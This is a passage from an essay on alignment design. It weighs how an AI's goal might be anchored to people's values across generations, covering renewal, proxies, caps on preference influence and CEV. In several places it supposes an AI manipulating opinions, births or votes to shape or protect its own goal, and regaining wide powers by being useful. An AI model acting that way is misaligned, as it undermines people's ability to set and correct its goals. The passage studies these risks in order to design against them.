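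Ines, born in the AI's thirtieth year, would be eight at the second renewal and 27 at the third. When the AI considers the dam in year 70, it includes her, but goes by what she wanted thirteen years earlier.

### Madison's reply

In his reply of February 1790, which University of Chicago Press reprints, James Madison warned that if all laws lapsed at regular intervals, property would lose value as each date approached. People would have less reason to work steadily towards distant goals, and the shrewd would profit from the uncertainty at others' expense. According to Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), he also pointed out that the living owe something for improvements the dead have made, and that some debts benefit people not yet born.

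An AI with an expiring goal would have the same trouble with long projects. Suppose planting a hillside costs 30 and yields 2 a year for centuries. If the designers score the AI only on what happens before the next renewal, it will plant only in the first four years of the 19-year term, when at least sixteen years of benefits remain. If they also score it on later years, it has a reason to influence the next anchor, since a new goal might lead it to cut the trees down.

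Madison thought the only solution was to infer that people tacitly consent to existing laws unless they object. This works less well for an anchored AI. Between renewals, Ines's objection would change nothing, so her silence is weak evidence of consent.

Some American states compromise by keeping their constitution in force but periodically asking voters whether they want a convention to revise it. New York has to ask every twenty years, and in 2017 voters said no. An AI could likewise keep its old goal unless people asked for a new one. This would avoid a period in which hospitals depended on an AI with no goal, but it would also let the AI protect its goal just by persuading people not to ask.

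### What each new anchor inherits

A new snapshot contains whatever the AI has already done to people's opinions. Suppose it shifts average support for some policy by $e$ percentage points between renewals, perhaps without meaning to, and a share $\lambda$ of each shift survives to the next renewal because people keep their opinions or teach them to their children. The $n$th renewal then takes in a total shift of

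$$e\left(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{n-1}\right)=e\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $e=5$ and $\lambda=0.8$, the total shift in support is 5 points at the first renewal and about 15 at the fourth, and it approaches 25 over time. A policy that 60% of people would otherwise have supported has lost its majority by the fourth renewal. By the third renewal, in year 57, about two-thirds of the people setting the new goal would never have lived under any other government.

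A limit on $e$ would help. Kanwal and Tran propose one in the form of a cap on how far an AI may move a person's preferences. They compare her expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes her preferences at time $t$, and $d$ measures distance. The gap must never exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget $B$.

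If $\pi_0$ is the policy of never acting, this measure fails for Ines, as Carroll and colleagues' did. But Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of $\pi_0$ open, and suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. The designers could start the comparison at Ines's birth and ask how her opinions would have developed if human teachers in the valley had taught her instead of the AI. This could avoid the nonidentity problem, because she exists in both cases. The comparison wouldn't show what she would have wanted in the baseline world, and it would miss anything the AI had done to her parents, but it would give the designers a way to measure the influence they want to limit.

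The cap has other flaws when designers apply it to whole populations. It compares averages, so an AI that turned a population of moderates into two equal camps of extremists could leave the distance at zero. It also doesn't stop the AI from selecting which families have children. Because the budget adds up differences over time, a difference of 2 points that lasts fifty years uses as much of the budget as a difference of 10 points that lasts ten. An AI that governed for centuries would exhaust any fixed budget. Resetting the budget at each renewal would avoid this, but then the shifts could accumulate from one anchor to the next as before.

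Kanwal and Tran offer the cap as a mathematical sketch and report no experiments with it. Even if the cap worked perfectly, renewal would relax two demands, because newcomers would wait their turn and the AI would have some effect on every goal after the first.

### Speaking for people who aren't there yet

Before the AI starts, designers could instead ask living people to speak for later generations. Nothing the AI does afterwards can change the answers these proxies give.

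*Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such proxies affect decisions. In a laboratory game, small groups stood for successive generations. Each group chose between a larger payment that left less for the next group and a smaller one that did not. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for later generations. In those groups, 60% of participants chose the smaller payment, compared with 28% in groups without such a member.

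Later studies tried the idea outside the laboratory. Hara and colleagues (2019) describe workshops in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where residents planned for the year 2060. Some groups spoke as themselves and others as people living in 2060, and their priorities differed. In a version of the game that Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran in Bangladesh, rural participants chose the sustainable option much more often than urban ones. So outcomes for future generations may depend heavily on who happens to be deciding for them.

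These results are encouraging evidence that people are willing to make sacrifices. They provide little evidence about whether a proxy can guess what somebody else will want, because everyone in the game knows that the next group would like more money. A proxy in 2025 would have to guess whether a woman in the valley in 2095 would rather have a river or a reservoir. The experiment also leaves out the nonidentity problem, because the previous group's choice doesn't affect who takes part next.

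Somebody also has to decide how many votes the proxies get. Suppose the island's designers ask twenty of the original hundred voters to vote a second time, as proxies for residents thirty years later, and fifteen of the twenty choose the harbour. The original vote was 52 to 48 for the forest, but with these votes added the harbour wins 63 to 57. With only four proxies, the harbour could at best tie.

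A proxy could also be software. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and the institutions around them need to be aligned together, partly because democracies take years to respond to things AI does quickly. In one example, a company's AI obtains permits for an infrastructure project that displaces large numbers of people before they can respond. The paper suggests that AI representatives with a detailed model of what people value could negotiate for them quickly enough.

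Such a representative might help Ines if the AI could approve a dam overnight. But Edelman and colleagues themselves object to existing proposals in which an AI extrapolates from people's past preferences, because those representatives aren't accountable and assume that preferences stay the same. The simplest remedy is to require the AI to ask her before it approves the dam. Proxies make most sense for decisions that somebody has to make before the people concerned are born, such as where to bury nuclear waste. For later decisions, the designers could meet the demand that each person count by her own preferences, and using proxies would mean giving that up.

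### Values without names

Using a list of names may be the mistake. The AI could instead record the range of values people hold when it is switched on, and serve that range no matter who holds those values later. Ines would then benefit if her values resembled those of anyone alive at the start.

Whether this changes anything depends on how the AI uses the range. If $F$ is the distribution of values among the people alive at switch-on, and the AI maximises the average

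$$\int V_v(w)\,dF(v),$$

where $V_v(w)$ is how good history $w$ is by values $v$, then it does exactly what it would do under the snapshot anchor. The names have gone but the votes are the same. If the AI instead updates the proportions to match the living population, it can affect its goal by changing how many people hold each view.

A more promising rule is to ignore proportions and choose something that everyone in the range could accept. Yudkowsky guesses that CEV would work roughly this way. It would "satisfice", or settle for a good enough outcome, across the possible wishes of humanity as a whole rather than seek anyone's ideal. It might only need to predict that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to a proposal, which is easier than predicting any individual's opinion.

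Suppose the island has a third option, a small jetty at the rocky end of the bay. The figures show how good each option is for a supporter of each side.

| Option | For a supporter of the forest | For a supporter of the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole forest | 10 | 2 |
| Build the large harbour | 1 | 6 |
| Build the jetty | 7 | 5 |

An AI that maximises the total for the original 52 and 48 people keeps the whole forest, which scores 616 points to the jetty's 604. If nobody in the range may get less than 4, only the jetty qualifies. The jetty still qualifies if 64 of the 80 newcomers want the harbour, or if all of them do, so the AI gains nothing by changing the proportions. Under this rule, the original islanders give up 12 of their 616 points.

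This works because both sides can live with a jetty. Some values leave no such room. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a related danger in a proposal for settling disagreements within CEV by bargaining. In that proposal, if the bargainers fail to agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people genuinely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failing to agree is worth at most

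$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01.$$

They would do better to give up the entire future and be left with nothing, which is worth zero. Guaranteeing a minimum for every set of values has a similar weakness, since a sadist's minimum might require victims.

The designers would have to leave some values out of the range. Arbital describes a filter for CEV that could do this. If the first attempt produces something terrible, a second attempt discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. People who lose influence this way can hardly complain, because they would have done the same to others. But a filter like this removes only disregard for other people, so it doesn't settle whether a demand for free rivers or for large families belongs in the range.

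Edelman and colleagues would instead filter out habits, group loyalties and the effects of manipulation, which they think preferences and slogans mix with people's values. They describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed and tried on people. A language model interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would focus on in choosing a reply. Some participants who began by citing the Bible came to care about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person grows wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method combines these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own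 value hadn't won.

If values of this kind are more widely shared than opinions about policy, they may also last longer. Ines might reject what the people of 2025 would have wanted done about the dam and still share their concern for families who have lived somewhere for generations. The study gives some reason to hope so, but its participants answered questions about values that they and their contemporaries held, not about whether they would accept the values of people seventy years older.

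Some later values will have no precedent. The forty million followers of the teacher who wanted rivers to run freely to the sea would count only to the extent that somebody in 2025 happened to want something similar. Anchoring to a range therefore doesn't give weight to newcomers' preferences in their own right, though it may treat most newcomers well.

### Who lets the newcomers in?

CEV would leave the decision about newcomers to the people it already counts. They could admit everyone at eighteen, everyone at birth, or nobody. This is attractive because the designers don't have to get the rule right on the first day.

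People who control admission can use it to win other disputes. Suppose the island's original hundred vote on whether to admit the eighty newcomers, based only on what they want for the bay. The AI predicts that 64 of the eighty will want the harbour, so the 52 who want the forest outvote the others and keep the newcomers out. If the AI had predicted that the newcomers would want the forest, the same 52 would have voted to admit them.

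Reflection may not solve this problem. CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more, including how the newcomers were likely to vote. Ideally, they would choose the rule without that knowledge. Arbital describes a similar technique for a different purpose. When one group's extrapolated wishes will be used to judge another's, the AI deletes any worry about being judged and any strategic thinking about what would happen after a refusal. Designers could similarly delete predictions about how newcomers would vote before asking who should be admitted.

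Yudkowsky reaches the same impartiality in a less technical way. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions and to include the whole world, so he follows that advice himself. We can decide whose values to include in the same way, by asking what rule we would have wanted the people of 1800 to adopt. Hardly anyone alive now would want them to have counted only themselves.

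A rule that admits everyone born later brings back the problem of numbers, because the AI could affect the goal by increasing births in some families. The counted group could reduce that influence by giving each generation a fixed total weight. If the eighty newcomers share fifty votes, each has five-eighths of a vote, and their generation would still have fifty votes if it grew by forty people. This is unfair to large generations, and the AI could still influence which opinions a generation held. The counted group could add other conditions, for example that the AI didn't choose the newcomers' teachers.

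Even a fair-minded first generation has a reason to hesitate before admitting newcomers at full weight. After thirty years only fifty of the original islanders are alive, so the eighty newcomers would be a majority of the living voters and could change the rules again. Yudkowsky would let a strong enough majority replace the rules entirely, because he worries that people would never agree on better ones if the starting rules always forced them to compromise. But then no admission is permanent. Designers could make it permanent, but they would then be deciding the matter themselves, which this repair was meant to avoid.

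Later generations have no say until the people who already count admit them, and counting the newcomers' actual preferences from then on lets the AI affect its own goal. The repair therefore mostly lets the first generation decide when to exchange the first problem for the second.

### Leaving the dam to the living

The remaining repair is to have the AI do less. Yudkowsky imagines that, if people chose to live under CEV, it would set a few background rules that work more like laws of nature than regulations, and leave individual lives alone. His example of a present rule is that people grow old, weaken and die, which he would like to change. The new rules should be predictable and few enough for anyone to learn.

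On the island, the rules might forbid anyone to kill or imprison the others or stop them voting, and require the AI to prevent a plague. The AI has no say in whether to clear the forest. The 130 living residents vote on that, and the harbour wins by 92 to 38. Ines votes on the dam in the same way. The anchor still gives her no say in the rules themselves, so this repair relaxes the demand that everyone count, but on far fewer questions.

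It also removes much of the reason for manipulation. An AI with no goal concerning the bay gains nothing by raising children to love the forest. But if someone rewards it for carrying out the islanders' decisions well, it has a reason to prefer voters who ask for easy things, as it would under the mixed rule. To avoid this, the residents would need to build the harbour themselves or use a system whose goal doesn't depend on how satisfied they are.

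Yudkowsky expected CEV to be replaced by something similar. A person's present decisions already carry some weight in her extrapolated volition, but what she would think with more knowledge can override them. As people become wiser, their decisions and their volitions should come to agree, and then a direct vote would decide matters in CEV's place. He describes the period before that as a breathing space in which humanity can grow up.

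Under a snapshot anchor, many of the people whose wisdom the AI was waiting for would be dead by the time of the vote, so the voters would have to include people it had never counted. Someone also has to decide when the voters are ready. If the AI decides by comparing their votes with its own predictions of what they would want on reflection, a population that has learned to agree with the AI would pass sooner than one that thinks for itself. A fixed date avoids this, much as a guardian's authority ends when a child turns eighteen, whether or not the child is wise. But the voters may then make mistakes that the AI could have prevented.

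The AI could still give them facts. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI may not add to the factual errors behind people's preferences, and may help to reduce them where the evidence is good. It would have to tell the islanders that the harbour is likely to silt up. The constraint applies only to facts, so people would still settle their moral disagreements themselves. Yudkowsky was warier of anything beyond that. He thought a superintelligence would harm people by arguing with them, or even by displaying its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies.

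Most rules, even basic ones, favour some generation. If the AI abolished death from old age and births continued at about 130 million a year, the 8.2 billion people alive at the start would remain a majority for about 63 years, compared with about 40 if people died as they do now. Almost everyone would welcome such a rule, but it would let the first generation outvote everyone born later for about two more decades.

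People could also dispute where to draw the line between background rules and everything else. A right not to lose one's home would save Ines's house whatever the voters wanted, while a right to electricity might require the dam. The first generation would have written either rule, and the more rights it wrote, the less later generations could decide for themselves.

A narrow AI might not stay narrow, either. Voters who had watched it stop a plague might ask it to run the hospitals, then the schools, then the bay. If the background rules forbid this, people who died long ago are limiting how the living can use their own government. If the rules allow it, the AI can regain a wide goal by being useful, and the voters who grant it that goal may have learned from the AI how useful it is.
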